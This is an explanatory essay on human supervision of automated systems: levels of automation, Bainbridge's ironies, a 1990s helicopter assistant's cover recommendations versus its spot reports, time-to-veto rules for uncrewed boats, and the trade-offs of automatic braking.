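# Human supervision of automated systems when inputs and outputs differ in criticality

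## Supervising automation: inputs, outputs and the cost of error

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, while the system does the task. Pilots using autopilot and operators in power station control rooms work this way. Each supervisor must decide which tasks the system may do alone, which need a person's approval each time, and which to leave to a person.

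The right choice can differ even between two tasks that arise from the same event. When a military crew meets an enemy, it has to take cover and tell headquarters what it has met. Designers of a helicopter assistant distinguished these two tasks in the 1990s. Taking cover is a protective response, an immediate action to prevent or limit harm, and a ten-second delay can kill the crew. Telling headquarters is an upward report, a message about an event to someone with wider authority. A ten-second delay in reporting may do no harm, but a wrong report can send other units to the wrong place.

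### The supervisor's five roles

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explained that a manager gives general directives, which the staff turn into detailed actions before summarizing the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with supervisory control, defined it in two ways. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it acts, senses the result and corrects itself, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. The broader sense also covers a computer that only turns raw data into a usable display, or expands a command into detailed steps without checking the outcome.

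Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The button gives the operator an override, which is the power to stop, reverse or replace what automation is doing.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles:

- Planning: working out what to do and how, including when to shut the process down.
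- Teaching: putting the plan into the computer (the 1984 report has "instructing").
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening: breaking in to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
- Learning: drawing on experience to plan better next time.

A later list from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, adds problem diagnosis as a role between monitoring and intervening. The roles form loops. The supervisor monitors and adjusts at very short intervals, returns from intervening to giving new instructions at longer intervals, and applies what they have learned to planning at the longest intervals.

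People therefore make much of the decision about delegation in advance, during planning and teaching. Pre-authorization is permission that a person gives before an event for automation to act without asking when the event occurs. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, a review of 25 years of cockpit assistants, Miller and Dorneich (2006) report that pilots generally gave this permission on the ground, before the mission.

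### Levels and stages of automation

Machines can have different degrees of authority. The best-known scale of machine authority comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
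| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in ample time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then informs the person |
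| 8 | The computer does the whole job and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and selects what to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person |

The largest step is probably between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the action goes ahead if the supervisor stays silent. If the designer fixes how long the supervisor has to object, that interval is the time-to-veto. Levels 7 to 9 give the machine nearly the same authority over the action and differ in what the supervisor is told afterwards. No level covers messages to anyone else, so a report to headquarters is a separate task that must be assigned its own level.

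The scale has drawn much criticism. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, point out that there is no proper guidance on applying it in different contexts, and that it has become less relevant even to its originators. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects more fundamentally that a single scale from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human control. It proposes two separate dimensions, so that a system can be high on both. The lift supports this, since its door closes by itself but the operator can take full command of it with one button. Single scales are still used, however. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, by the role left to the user. At the second of its five levels, the user is a collaborator who can take over at any point. At the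 fifth, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a different fix, which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from none to full.

Nuclear power plants show why it helps to rate the automation of each function separately. In the plants of their day, as Sheridan and Hennessy described them, an extreme abnormality triggered the emergency systems electronically, for instance to inject coolant at high pressure, while operators managed less threatening failures entirely themselves. In a lesser failure, instruments collect the readings and alarms do part of the analysis, but people choose the remedy and carry it out, so automation is high at the early stages and low at the later ones.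 In an extreme abnormality, the same plant is automatic from the first reading to the injection of coolant. A single rating for the whole plant would hide these differences. Functions are still rated separately in medicine, where *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, requires autonomy to be described by function and level.

To choose a level of automation for each stage, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens first considered its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They then applied two secondary criteria: how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are. These criteria interact, because a device that errs once in a thousand times may be reliable enough to sort readings for an operator but far too unreliable to act alone where each error kills someone.

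### Criticality, inputs and outputs

Miller and Dorneich call a domain highly critical when errors can have larger and more immediate consequences for the operator. Their example is a pilot, who can very quickly die or end a career through one mistake in manoeuvring or firing a weapon. To cover more cases, criticality can be defined as how large and how immediate the harm is, to the operator or to other people, if a task is done wrongly, late or not at all. It belongs to a task rather than to a whole domain, since one cockpit contains tasks of very different criticality.

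Automation can contribute inputs or outputs to a task. An input is information or advice that automation prepares for the supervisor's own decision, such as a map with the threats marked on it. An output is an action or message that leaves the supervisor and the automation and affects others. Engineers also use "input" for the sensor data or commands that enter a machine, which is the meaning to expect in the technical literature.

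Miller and Dorneich offer some evidence that people treat inputs and outputs differently. They compared the cockpit assistants with "augmented cognition" systems, which estimate an operator's mental state from bodily signals. The augmented cognition systems almost exclusively changed displays, while the cockpit assistants could operate communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons if the pilot allowed it. Developers of the display systems were more tolerant of risk and of near-autonomous designs. Developers of the assistants had to win over mistrustful pilots and built in explicit permissions. Miller and Dorneich say the comparison is their opinion, and they acknowledge that the assistants' developers may also have been more cautious because their systems were closer to real use.

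Caution about outputs makes sense because a person can discard a bad input before it has consequences, provided they have the time and knowledge to notice the error. A false altitude reading can bring down an aircraft even though it goes only to the pilot, while a routine position message sent to outsiders hardly matters. A task's criticality is therefore separate from whether its result stays with the supervisor or goes to others.

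Two further properties, severity and available time, are easy to confuse. Severity is the size of the harm, and available time is how long anyone has to act before the harm occurs or becomes unavoidable. A lift door closing on a passenger leaves about a second and might cause a bruise, whereas a mistake in an aircraft's maintenance schedule may leave weeks and could kill hundreds of people. Cockpit work tends to combine high severity with little time, which may be why Miller and Dorneich's definition includes both.

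Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how much is lost in doing so. A factory that halts a production line unnecessarily can restart it but loses some output. Messages are harder to classify. The sender can correct a mistaken report in seconds, but the recipient may already have acted on it, and nobody can make the recipient forget confidential information. An urgent action is sometimes easier to reverse than a report that could have waited an hour.

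### False alarms and misses

Automation that responds to events can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, by warning or acting when nothing is wrong, or it can miss a problem, by failing to warn or act when something is. Setting a given detector to respond to fainter signs reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

The rarity of the event matters as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose a danger arises in one hour out of 10,000, and the detector catches 99 dangers in 100 but also goes off in one quiet hour out of 100. Over 10,000 hours it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one. If each alarm lights a lamp, the false alarms cause 100 wasted glances. If each alarm makes a vehicle swerve or sends a message to the police, they cause 100 wrong actions. A detector that is adequate for an input can therefore be unacceptable for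 an output. Comparing expected harm, which weights each kind of error by its likelihood and severity, quantifies this difference.

Errors also change how people behave later. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its actual reliability. Operators who distrust a system spend much of their time checking its low-level functions, and past some point they prefer to do the job themselves. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to an algorithm although they had evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

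### What automation leaves to the supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against automating routine work and relying on a person to handle emergencies. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

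Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with few actions and no overshoot, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After long enough spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant decays in the same way. The operator also lacks a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

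Monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can signal abnormal conditions, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and considers more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

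The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and contains no experiment of its own. Later experience has tended to support it. Tsamados and colleagues cite the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a history of firing on friendly aircraft. A US Army investigation found that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking, but it also found unclear procedures and missing training standards, so monitoring was only part of the problem.

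AI agents make the monitoring problem worse. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence every hour. If the researcher approves each reply, the agent saves no work, and if she reviews only overall patterns, she learns of harm too late. Baum and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's effort must shift from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, with conditions set in advance for when the agent must hand a matter back. Their account is philosophical, but it matches some of what programmers do. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and then studied public discussions on Reddit, where one common strategy was to concentrate effort in planning. The study describes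 habits but does not measure how many errors they catch. The 19 developers also heard Sheridan's five roles explained before they diagrammed their own work, which may have biased the diagrams towards his scheme.

Bainbridge's advice on whether machines should act alone in an emergency depended on how much time was available and how easily the process could be shut down. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down and has to be stabilized, and well-drilled manual responses may gain time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurized water reactor, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of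 failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built.

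## A helicopter crew's assistant: finding cover and reporting the enemy

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was an experimental computer system that the US Army commissioned in the 1990s for the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter. It treated taking cover and reporting to headquarters as separate tasks. It followed the Pilot's Associate, an Air Force programme for single-seat fighters that began in the mid-1980s and reached full simulated missions by 1991. Miller and Dorneich put the cost of the helicopter programme at nearly $80 million, which made it the Army's largest research and development effort for much of its life.

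Developers chose the word "associate" over "drone", "assistant" and "coach". They wanted automation that could start work by itself, and even interrupt the pilot, but always to serve the pilot's goals.

The helicopter version first flew in October 1998, on a modified Apache. Boeing (1999), the main contractor, announced the following July that the prototype had logged more than 90 flight hours and would need further tests before the Army could field it. A year later Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the Army wanted to install the system in 218 older Apaches, starting in 2007. But in 2006 Miller and Dorneich still called Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, the most fully deployed associate system. The evidence on the helicopter system comes from simulators and test flights.

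### How the assistant followed a mission

The helicopter had two layers of automation. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999), co-written with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, describes the lower layer as advanced but conventional sensors, radios and targeting devices that each did one job without any model of what the crew wanted. An upper layer of software combined their data, planned routes and battle positions, and rearranged the cockpit displays to suit the current task.

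The upper layer relied on a network of tasks that specialists prepared before take-off, each with conditions that marked its start and end. In flight, the software compared sensor readings and the pilots' actions with this network to estimate what the crew was doing. An unexpected enemy started a task called "actions on contact". In Miller's example, this task contained a manoeuvre to avoid detection, a sensor scan to establish the extent of the threat, and a "spot report", a message to higher command about the contact. The example, from approach through attack to departure, lasts about two minutes.

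The sensors miss some threats, such as small-arms fire, so the software also inferred enemy contact from the crew's behaviour, including evasive turns, pointing weapons and radio calls. Because these inferences could be wrong, the designers gave each pilot four small lit buttons that showed the software's current estimate of the mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the automation. A pilot could press a button to replace a wrong estimate. The crew could therefore instruct the system in flight as well as by pre-authorization on the ground, for example by telling it to stop helping with an attack they did not mean to make.

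For each task, the crew approved in advance a set of permitted ways to divide the work. Miller gives three for the spot report:

- The copilot does the report alone.
- The automation does it, subject to the copilot's final approval.
- The automation does it alone, with no approval.

During the mission the software was to choose among the permitted ways. A crew could also mark one of them as strongly preferred, but the software would weigh that preference against other benefits, such as a lighter workload. At a busy enough moment the saving in workload could outweigh the preference, so pilots who wanted to read every report before it left the aircraft had to leave the third option out of the permitted set.

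### Two patterns for one enemy contact

The architect Christopher Alexander introduced design patterns in 1977. For example, a room may need to be sunny without overheating. Architects have addressed this with extended eaves, blinds, tinted glass and windows that face away from the hottest sun, each suited to different circumstances. Miller's *Sub-patterns for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2016) applied the idea to supervisory control. The chapter pairs each "solution pattern" with a "problem pattern" that lists the conflicting demands and their priorities, so that designers can tell when a solution is appropriate.

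People use supervisory control to reach goals in a particular way without doing all the work or having all the skills themselves. Delegation makes this possible, but Miller, building on earlier work with Parasuraman, describes a trade-off between the person's workload, the system's unpredictability to that person, and the combined competence of person and automation. At a given level of competence, delegating more lowers the workload but raises the unpredictability, and taking work back does the reverse. Better design can sometimes lower both workload and unpredictability.

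The three ways of handling the spot report fall at different points on this trade-off. A copilot who writes the report knows what it says, but has less attention for the flight during its most dangerous minutes. Fully automatic reporting takes none of the crew's attention, but they may not know what headquarters has been told. With approval, someone in the crew has to spend time reading a draft.

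Miller then lists six variables that distinguish one form of supervisory control from another:

- Delegation method: the supervisor can state goals, plans, constraints or values. Goals leave the automation more freedom, while plans make it more predictable but also more brittle.
- Separation: the distance in time and space between the instruction and the work. Miller's hypothesis is that instructions are most detailed at middling distances. A supervisor close by can simply step in, and a very distant one knows too little about conditions to give detailed orders.
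- Task span: the amount of work that one instruction covers. A larger task saves more effort but can hide errors.
- Autonomy level: how far the automation can go without permission, review or interruption.
- Processing stage: which of the four stages of a task the automation performs.
- Connectivity: whether the arrangement assumes constant contact between supervisor and automation. If contact may fail, the automation has to stop safely or fall back on broader instructions from an earlier time.

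The chapter labels the helicopter system's search for cover "Prepare High Criticality Input" and its spot report "Provide Medium Criticality Output".

| Variable | Cover locations | Spot report |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation method | Mainly a goal (to have recommendations), with constraints and values on what makes a good location | Mainly a goal (to have the report prepared and sent), with constraints on when it may go without explicit approval |
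| Separation | Essentially none | Some separation in time, because permission to send automatically comes before the mission |
| Task span | Very narrow: compute locations and present them | Fairly narrow, but it also includes sending |
| Autonomy level | Very high: the crew cannot override or interrupt the recommendation | Intermediate: the crew normally reviews and edits the report first |
| Processing stage | Gathering and analysing information | Gathering and analysing information, and carrying out the action |
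| Connectivity | Continuous | Continuous |

The "very high" autonomy in the first column covers only a few steps. When the system detected contact, it first estimated whether the pilots needed and wanted to react. If so, it had simpler software search the terrain for places that the aircraft could reach quickly and where known threats could not see or hit it. It then determined whether the results were important enough to display. The crew could not interrupt any of these steps, but the automation did not fly the helicopter to cover. Boeing (1999) described the same division of labour in an October press release, which said that the system could initiate actions on contact and offer "safety areas", and that the pilot could accept or reject any action it suggested.

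The arrangement makes sense when seconds matter, because asking permission to compute a suggestion would waste time and prevent little harm. But a pilot under fire also has hardly any time to check the suggestion. A hollow that is safe from every known threat may be visible to an unknown one. The system could also wrongly infer that the pilots did not want to react, and show nothing. Miller and Dorneich add a legal concern about inputs. They write that the laws of war require a human to make the final decision to use force, and that automation that reduces a person's control over the information behind that decision may conflict with this requirement even if it never fires a weapon.

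A person normally had to review the spot report before the system sent it. Pre-authorization could remove that step, subject to conditions such as the crew's workload. If the system sends reports unreviewed when the pilots are busiest, it spares them a review when they have the least time for it and spares headquarters the longest delays. But the crew is also busiest when the situation is most confused, and drafts are most likely to need correcting then. Labeling these reports as unreviewed would ease the problem, though the chapter does not include such a label.

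Miller treats the two functions a little unevenly. The crew authorized both before the mission, but Miller counts only the report as separated in time for that reason. All six variables describe the relationship between the supervisor and the automation, which the chapter acknowledges as its focus. They leave out the people who receive the report, even though a wrong report would mislead them.

### What the 1998 simulation tested

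Before the flight tests, the developers ran full-mission simulations at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Four two-pilot crews took part. Each pilot had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator over two weeks. People played the operations centre, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying aircraft.

Each crew flew 14 partial missions of 20 to 50 minutes and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. In half the missions of each type, the crew had both layers of automation, and in the other half they had only the lower layer of advanced equipment. The developers varied the order between crews to limit the effects of practice. The comparison was demanding because the baseline was better equipped than an ordinary helicopter of the time.

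The pilots' average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 57 with the lower layer alone and 46 with both layers. The difference was statistically significant, and it appeared in mental, physical and time demands and in effort. The pilots did not rate their own performance significantly higher with both layers, but on other questions they judged themselves over half a point more effective on a five-point scale across four kinds of mission task.

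The developers had set an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 as the threshold for a satisfactory display behaviour, and three of the four behaviours they tested met it. The four were choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and panning and zooming the map. The pilots generally rated these between "of use" and "of considerable use", and reported correcting them between "seldom" and "now and then". They could switch any of the behaviours off, but all eight pilots left everything on throughout their full missions.

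These are the opinions of eight people who had just spent two weeks learning the system. Miller notes that the objective performance data were still being analyzed. *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, by Benes and Robertson, gives Boeing's account of the tests.

The simulation provides much less evidence about the two patterns. The developers lacked the time and money to implement task allocation, so the report pattern went untested. No crew chose among the three ways of handling a spot report or saw the software choose for them. The published ratings concern how the system arranged information on the screens and do not single out the cover recommendations. Arranging information is automation of inputs, and the ratings support the view that pilots will accept a good deal of it.

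The pilots rated the system 4.15 out of 5 for starting "actions on contact" when it should, where 4 meant "frequently". They rated it 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for starting the task when they meant to carry on past the threat. In those cases the system was wrong about the crew's intentions, but the threat was there. The cover suggestions would have been unwelcome, but a spot report saying that the crew had met an enemy would have been true. When the software infers contact from a sharp turn, there may be no enemy. An unneeded cover suggestion then takes the crew a glance to dismiss, but an automatic report would inform headquarters of an enemy who may not exist. Because the same trigger can be wrong for one task and right for the other, a single measure of its accuracy is not enough to decide how much to automate each.

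Miller concluded that pilots would tolerate occasional mistakes, perhaps because the system was highly predictable and showed them its estimate of their intentions. The mistakes they tolerated, however, appeared on their own screens. Planned improvements included better ways to suppress "actions on contact" during a deliberate attack.

### Criticality or direction?

The two examples differ in both direction and criticality, since one is a highly critical input and the other is an output of medium criticality. If the automation has more freedom with the input, the reason could be either difference or a combination of the two. Two examples are therefore not enough to support a general rule that automation should act freely on urgent, highly critical inputs but wait for a person with less critical outputs.

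The two explanations give different answers for the missing combinations, highly critical outputs and less critical inputs. Releasing decoys against an incoming missile is a highly critical output. If high criticality justifies autonomy, the system should release them by itself, but if only inputs can skip human review, it should ask first. A routine fuel estimate is a less critical input. Under the first explanation it would need some human review, which seems absurd because no pilot would want to approve the calculation. This suggests that criticality is not what exempts an input from review. The decoy example suggests that an output may sometimes be exempt too, if there is no time to ask.

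There is also a problem with the way the chapter measures criticality. Miller writes that spot reports are far less critical than "deploying to cover". Deploying to cover is the pilot's task, however, and the automation only prepares for it. The recommendation takes its high rating from the action it serves. Comparing like with like requires splitting both functions:

| | Taking cover | Reporting the contact |
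|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The automation computes locations without asking | The automation drafts the report |
| Action | The pilot flies there | The crew reviews and sends the report, unless it has pre-authorized sending |

Preparation is automatic in both columns, except in crews that leave the report entirely to the copilot. In the bottom row, the more critical action stays with the pilot, and only the less critical one can go ahead without approval at the time. The helicopter system therefore gave automation less freedom over more critical actions, the reverse of what the pattern names first suggest.

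Even the report's "medium" rating is debatable. The Army intended the system for scouting as well as attack, and a scout's purpose is to report. A message that warns other units of an ambush may save more lives than the crew's own escape. The rating is Miller's judgement, made in hindsight about a system Miller helped build. The chapter uses the rating to illustrate a notation and says only that the approach "seems" workable.

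### Airliners with one pilot on board

*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues in the same 2016 volume, covers one of the missing combinations. It examines a NASA concept in which a single pilot would fly a domestic airliner with support from automation, a dispatcher on the ground and, when necessary, a pilot flying by remote control. The paper diagrams the links between these parties as supervisory, cooperative or for communication only, and works through three hypothetical flights.

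In the first flight, a fuel tank leaks, and a sensor alerts both the pilot and the dispatcher without anyone reviewing the alert. The pilot asks the automation to diagnose the fault and then to manage the fuel, so it opens a valve and switches off pumps. The researchers place this at level 9 of the ten-level scale, where the automation chooses what to tell the person. Later the pilot has the automation arrange the diversion with air traffic control. In the second flight, which has to avoid a thunderstorm, the pilot talks to the controller directly. Shively and colleagues note this difference between the diagrams, but the diagrams describe who does what more than they justify it, and the criticality of the two conversations doesn't explain the difference.

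The third flight is approaching Washington when the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The automation alerts the pilot and the dispatcher, and a controller orders the pilot to correct course. The automation calculates the last moment a correction can help and warns the pilot of what will follow. When the pilot does nothing, the automation locks the pilot out, alerts the dispatcher again and steers the aircraft back. The dispatcher can return control to the pilot.

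Here the automation carries out a highly critical output and sends the messages about it without approval, both because time is short and because the person who would normally approve is the source of the danger. The case therefore does not show that automation should act alone whenever 30 seconds remain. False alarms are a problem here too, since a pilot may turn off course for a good reason. Shively and colleagues do not estimate how often the automation would lock out such a pilot.

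Their main finding was that the diagram hardly changed when the automation supervised the pilot instead of the pilot supervising the automation, because the notation had no explicit measure of authority. They concluded that they might need to add one. Miller's autonomy level partly fills that gap. The researchers also admitted to long debates over which pieces of software counted as intelligent agents and which as tools. None of the three flights was an experiment.

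### Uncrewed naval vessels

Ten years later, researchers at the Dutch organization TNO used design patterns for a surveillance mission in which one person supervises several uncrewed boats. Their paper, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), extends an eight-level scale from NASA. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) devised the scale to set the autonomy of each spacecraft function separately, because they objected to the assumption that complete autonomy should be the goal for every system.

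The most important of the eight levels are 4 and 6. At level 4, "task delegation", the automation proposes ranked tasks and a person selects one. At level 6, "goal delegation", the automation carries out the best option, and the person can intervene only after it has begun. Van Tuijn and colleagues built an interface for each level and had two experts in naval operations evaluate both in a three-step scenario, from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts did not clearly prefer either level overall, and each had strengths in different situations. The team then designed a mixed pattern with a new interface, which two other experts evaluated in a similar way.

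In the mixed pattern, the automation gathers information and makes a first interpretation with little supervision, though the operator can open the unfiltered data. It then proposes ranked actions with reasons, and the operator can add others. The automation carries out safety-critical or escalatory actions "only after human approval". It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, without asking, and the operator learns of them afterwards and can override them where physically possible.

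This matches the helicopter system once inputs and outputs are separated. Preparation runs automatically, routine actions can also run automatically, and critical actions wait for a person. The pattern does not include a message to higher command, so it does not specify who would report an action the boats took by themselves.

The division between critical and routine actions is less clear than it seems. Keeping two boats apart counts as routine, presumably because a needless turn does little harm. But failing to turn can sink a boat, so avoiding a collision is a critical task that should run automatically. An escalatory act, such as warning off another ship, is critical mainly because of the harm it can do if it is wrong. Using one rule for both "safety-critical" and "escalatory" actions risks delaying the first kind in order to control the second. A better rule would depend on whether acting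 or waiting is more dangerous.

The evidence for the mixed pattern is thin. Van Tuijn and colleagues write that expert evaluation "confirmed" that such patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities, but they consulted four experts in two rounds and concede in their conclusion that the claims still need full evaluation. The more detailed pattern that governs approval has the status "Concept". TU Delft describes an earlier set of patterns for disaster response, in which a pattern could be "Proto" (still under construction) or "Grounded" (for example, through validation in an experiment). By that standard, neither the naval pattern nor the two helicopter patterns are grounded.

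Expert opinion is also a weak guide to this question. Miller and Dorneich found that users often changed their first ideas about how they would like to work with an associate system after even brief use of a real one. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether frameworks of automation levels are useful for design at all, because they doubt that the levels predict how people will perform. The naval framework also helps engineers, commanders and policymakers discuss the same system, which it could do even if its levels predicted nothing. But choosing level 4 for one stage and level 6 for another is a prediction about performance that nobody has yet tested.

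### When silence counts as approval

The word "approval" has two meanings in the naval pattern. In the general description, a critical action happens only after a person has approved it. In the detailed version, the system acts after explicit approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval", so an action in the "human-approved" mode can go ahead without anyone approving it. The definition of level 4 contains the same rule, under which the automation carries out its own proposal if the operator selects nothing within a set time.

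On Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, this is the step from approval at level 5 to veto at level 6. Yet van Tuijn and colleagues describe the human at their level 4 as "in the loop", their term for an operator who must stay actively engaged. They also let designers "hard-lock" a critical task so that nobody can switch it to autonomous mode during the mission, but this does not solve the problem, because the locked task stays in the human-approved mode, which as written includes expiry.

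A silent operator may agree with the proposal, or may be busy, confused or injured. Operators are especially likely to be busy when they supervise several vessels. Suppose four boats each send a proposal at the same moment, each interval lasts 30 seconds, and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge one proposal. The operator can judge two before time runs out, and the other two actions go ahead without a completed judgement. Proposals would be likely to pile up like this in the third step of the naval scenario, the acute threat.

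Proceeding on silence can still be the right rule. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is wrong when the operator has stayed silent, *A* the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal, and *W* the harm from failing to carry out a right one. Proceeding then has the lower expected harm when

*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If a boat proposes a turn to avoid a collision, a needless turn might do 1 unit of harm and a collision 100, so proceeding is better unless the proposal is wrong more than about 99% of the time. If it proposes an escalatory act, wrongly escalating might do 100 units of harm and missing an opportunity 1, so proceeding is better only if the proposal is wrong less than about 1% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why the two actions need different expiry rules. If the supervisor doesn't respond in time, the turn should go ahead and the escalatory act should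 be cancelled.

A helicopter crew that pre-authorizes its spot reports explicitly approves them, but before it knows what they will contain. An operator facing a time-to-veto can see the actual proposal but may never respond. The naval pattern allows both, since operators can also set the execution modes before the mission. Neither pre-authorization nor an unused veto is the same as a person approving a particular action at the time, and a log that records all three as "human-approved" would make it hard to establish afterwards who had decided what.

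The timer also depends on what Miller calls connectivity. The helicopter's pilots sat beside their automation, while the operator of an uncrewed boat relies on a radio link that can fail or that an enemy can jam. If the link drops during the interval, the operator cannot veto anything. The timer for an escalatory act would then have to stop, but a boat about to hit something should still turn.

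## Automatic braking: warning drivers or acting for them

In the helicopter system, the automation suggested places to take cover and the pilot flew there, but some cars can act without the driver. When the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver does not react, these cars can sound a warning (an input) or apply the brakes (an output). Emergency braking is a highly critical output that must happen within seconds, a combination that neither helicopter pattern covered. It also requires no upward report, so the protective response can be examined alone.

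Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to compare the two designs. They questioned a common principle in human factors research, that the human must have final authority over the automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan objected that a driver may miss or misjudge a hazard, or may understand the situation perfectly but have too little time to respond.

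### A model of warning and braking

The model describes each moment by the state of the road and the state of the driver. The road is unsafe (U) if the vehicle ahead is braking hard, and safe (S) otherwise. The driver is either taking action (A), here braking, or not (NA). The computer estimates both states from its sensors and can get either wrong. Quotation marks show the computer's estimates, so P("U" | U) is the probability that it recognizes an unsafe road as unsafe, and P("U" | S) is the probability that it mistakes a safe road for an unsafe one.

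The computer checks the road first. If the road seems safe, it does nothing more. If the road seems unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. Only when the road seems unsafe ("U") and the driver does not seem to be braking ("NA") does it intervene. One design warns the driver, and the other applies the brakes.

Suppose the road really is unsafe and the driver really is inactive. Automatic braking prevents the accident if both readings are right. If errors in the two readings are independent of each other, the probability is their product:

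P(braking prevents the accident) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA).

A warning depends on the same two readings and also on a driver who responds to it properly and in time:

P(warning prevents the accident) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver responds | warning).

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning, however good or bad the sensors are. In an invented example, the computer detects 98% of unsafe situations and correctly recognizes an inactive driver 99% of the time, so braking prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, of the accidents. If drivers heed 70% of warnings, warning prevents about 68%.

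Now suppose the road is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing. The system activates falsely if the computer detects a danger that isn't there and correctly notes that the driver is not braking:

P(false activation) = P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA).

The probability of a false activation is the same whether the system warns the driver or brakes by itself, because the driver responds only after the activation. If 99% of moments are safe and the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe moment out of 1,000, the probability is 0.00099 for both designs. But a false warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in later warnings, whereas false braking may cause another vehicle to hit the car from behind.

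The computer can also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this error to be rare, because a car's electronics can easily detect braking. Its effects are also mild under either design. An unnecessary warning may confuse the driver, and unnecessary automatic braking may make the car brake a little harder than the driver intended.

The model simplifies in ways that favour automatic braking. It assumes that braking prevents the accident whenever the computer applies the brakes in a dangerous situation, though on ice or at high speed it may only soften the impact. It also leaves out how much worse false braking is than a false warning, and the choice between the designs depends on that.

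### When braking is worth its false alarms

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) include costs in a criterion for comparing a human with automation at detecting failures. The criterion combines each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms with the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of the outcomes. They note that the method can also compare different modes of automation. The following illustration takes the same approach with invented figures and is not a result from either paper.

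Suppose the road becomes unsafe in one of every 100,000 moments in which the driver is inactive. Over 100,000 such moments, braking prevents about 0.97 crashes and warning about 0.68, while the computer activates falsely about 99 times. Braking therefore prevents about 0.29 more crashes than warning but replaces 99 false warnings with 99 false brakings, or about 340 false brakings for each additional crash prevented. Braking has the lower expected harm if a crash does more than about 340 times the extra harm that a false braking does compared with a false warning.

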